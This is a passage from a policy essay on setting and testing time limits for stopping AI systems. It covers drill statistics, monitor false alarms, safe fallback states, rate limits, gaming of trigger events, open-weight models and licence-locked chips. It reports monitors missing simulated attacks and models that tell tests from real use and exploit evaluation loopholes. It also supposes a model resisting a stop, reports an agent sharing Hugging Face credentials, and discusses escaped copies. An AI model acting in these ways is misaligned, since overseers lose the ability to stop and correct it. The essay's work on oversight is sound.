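A company can pass a test based on average stopping time even if some of its stops are dangerously slow. Suppose a company holds 20 drills with a limit of 59 seconds. The system stops in 20 seconds in 18 of them and takes 400 seconds in each of the other two. The average is 58 seconds, so the company would pass. At Knight's rate of loss, each of the two slow stops would have cost about $68 million. The company would fail under the model clause because only 90% of its drills met the limit.

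An average also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Axios reports that Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks to be difficult, so real detection rates may be better. But if half the faults in a drill go undetected, the company can meet a time limit for at most half of them, however long the limit is.

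A tester needs many drills to be confident in the result. A company whose systems stop in time only 90% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of passing 20 drills in a row. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops meet the limit, the tester needs 59 drills without a failure, or 93 drills with only one failure. Both figures hold only if the drills are independent and resemble real faults.

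Fifty-nine drills a year is more than one a week, which is reasonable for stopping a single agent or a test copy, but not for stopping a service with millions of users. A company could drill the full shutdown live once or twice a year, though that would prove much less. Even a company that meets the 95% standard may be slow one time in 20, which is a good reason to combine the standard with a rate limit.

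The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might therefore stop in a drill but resist in an emergency. Testers can partly avoid this problem by using a simple scripted program to cause the fault and cutting off that program's access from outside, so that the result does not depend on a model's cooperation. However, such a drill does not test whether a capable model could get around the stop.

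### False stops

A system that stops automatically will sometimes stop unnecessarily. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on its Astra model might flag legitimate work by mistake and slow, pause or end tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

Because serious faults are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. For example, a service might run a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are harmful. If its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

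Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what each alarm stops. If an alarm pauses one session for five minutes, about one session in 1,000 is delayed needlessly. If each alarm shut down the whole service for five minutes, the false alarms alone would cause more than 80 hours of shutdown a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, each five-minute shutdown would cost about $190,000 in revenue. With so many false alarms, shutting down the whole service at every alarm would be worthwhile only if a real fault did more than about $21 million of damage.

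Having people check every alarm before a session is paused would take 500 hours a day for the 1,000 false alarms alone, at 30 minutes each. That would require more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Pausing the session automatically and having a person review it afterwards is cheaper. Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates for its own system at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

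For a wider stop, the operator could require two monitors to agree, just as many reactors require agreement between two of four instruments. If the two monitors made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about one false alarm a day and catch eight of the ten harmful sessions instead of nine. But two AI monitors trained on similar data would probably make some of the same mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less.

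### Stops that are dangerous themselves

Stopping some systems does more harm than letting them run badly. Suppose a fault makes an ambulance service's software misjudge one emergency call in 100, and tired staff who rank the calls by hand misjudge one in 50. Stopping the software would double the mistakes. The authority should therefore measure the permitted loss against what would happen without the system. The ambulance service ought to keep the software running and have staff check its decisions until a repaired version is ready.

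This comparison is too difficult to make during an emergency, so the operator has to choose in advance the safe state in paragraph 5 of the model clause, as pipeline operators must if they want to leave a valve open for longer than 30 minutes. The safe state might be an earlier version of the model, a slower mode that a person supervises, or a manual procedure. Staff have to practise using it, since a hospital that has not ranked patients by hand for three years may no longer do it well.

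Organisations that depend on a model need plans too. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes that developers, governments and others tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular events and how they would decide. If a hospital knew that its supplier would switch to last month's model after a certain type of alert, it could test that model beforehand.

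These measures reduce the danger but do not remove it. If a system is so important that it cannot stop safely and has no adequate replacement, a time limit is unsuitable, and the authority would instead have to restrict in advance what the system may do.

### Harm that nobody can measure

The formulas need a harm rate, which is unknown for many AI systems. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

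A time limit can be set even when the rate of harm is uncertain. If experts think that a system could cause between $10,000 and $1 million of harm a minute, it would reach a permitted loss of $1 million in between one and 100 minutes. An authority that wants to be safe would set the limit at one minute, which would give the company a reason to collect evidence that the true rate is lower.

A rate limit avoids some of the guesswork. An authority may not know how many wrong payments a new agent would make, but it knows that an agent capped at $200,000 a minute cannot send more than that. The operator can also cap messages, deletions, new accounts and connections to other companies' computers.

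This doesn't work if a tiny action can do great harm. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents shared 14 Hugging Face credentials with the others. The credentials would have fitted into a short text message, so a limit on the amount of data would not have stopped the agent from sharing them. Nor would it stop a single dangerous instruction from reaching someone building a weapon. For such cases the operator needs prior approval or complete isolation, and no stopping time above zero is defensible.

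The permitted loss is also a political choice. A formula can convert a $10 million limit into 59 seconds for Knight's software, but it can't determine whether a $10 million loss is acceptable. A written number is easier to argue about than a word like "promptly".

### Gaming the starting event

A company can delay the start of a time limit by delaying the event that triggers it. For American pipelines, that event is the identification of a rupture, which took more than 17 hours at Marshall. If the time limit in an AI law began only at the highest level of alert, a developer could delay it by making its monitors less sensitive or classifying fewer alerts as serious.

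An AI system might prevent a time limit from starting without trying to. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, so a time limit triggered by their alerts would not have started.

Paragraph 2 of the model clause counts time from the first harmful action, so an operator gains nothing by switching off its monitors. It is still responsible for the harm that builds up while nobody is watching. Investigators may have to reconstruct the first harmful action afterwards, as Hugging Face did, and the operator might dispute which action that was. A drill avoids this dispute because the tester starts the fault and knows the exact time.

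Operators might also dismiss alerts too readily. Under paragraph 3, a dismissal needs a named employee and recorded evidence, so an inspector can compare dismissed alerts with what happened next. If a company dismisses 500 serious alerts in a year and 40 of them turn out to be real, the authority has a reason to demand an automatic stop.

### Systems outside the developer's control

A developer can't stop a model that runs on someone else's computers. The French developer Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios (2026) that the businesses that use its models decide how to deploy them and can build in the safety controls they need. If so, those businesses should have the duty to stop the system. That is why the model clause uses the word "operator". Under the clause, a bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has to set a permitted loss and hold drills, whoever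 trained the model.

This works less well for small operators and not at all for criminals. Somani and colleagues note that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, which makes it harder to detect a loss of control. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone notices. An escaped copy has no operator who would comply with a duty to stop it.

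The organisations that receive an AI system's requests can still limit the damage without knowing which model is behind them. A bank can cap transfers, a host can delay deletions and a software registry can refuse new accounts, as RubyGems did for four days in May 2026. These measures burden the likely victims, who did not create the risk, and legitimate users, such as those who had to wait to join RubyGems.

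A more ambitious idea is to control the chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. By withholding the licence, an authority could cut off a system's computing power wherever it was running. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need much stronger protection against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the technology into every such chip. The licence period would determine how long stopping a system could take. If a chip had to renew its licence every 24 hours, an escaped copy could keep running for up to a day after the authority decided to stop it.
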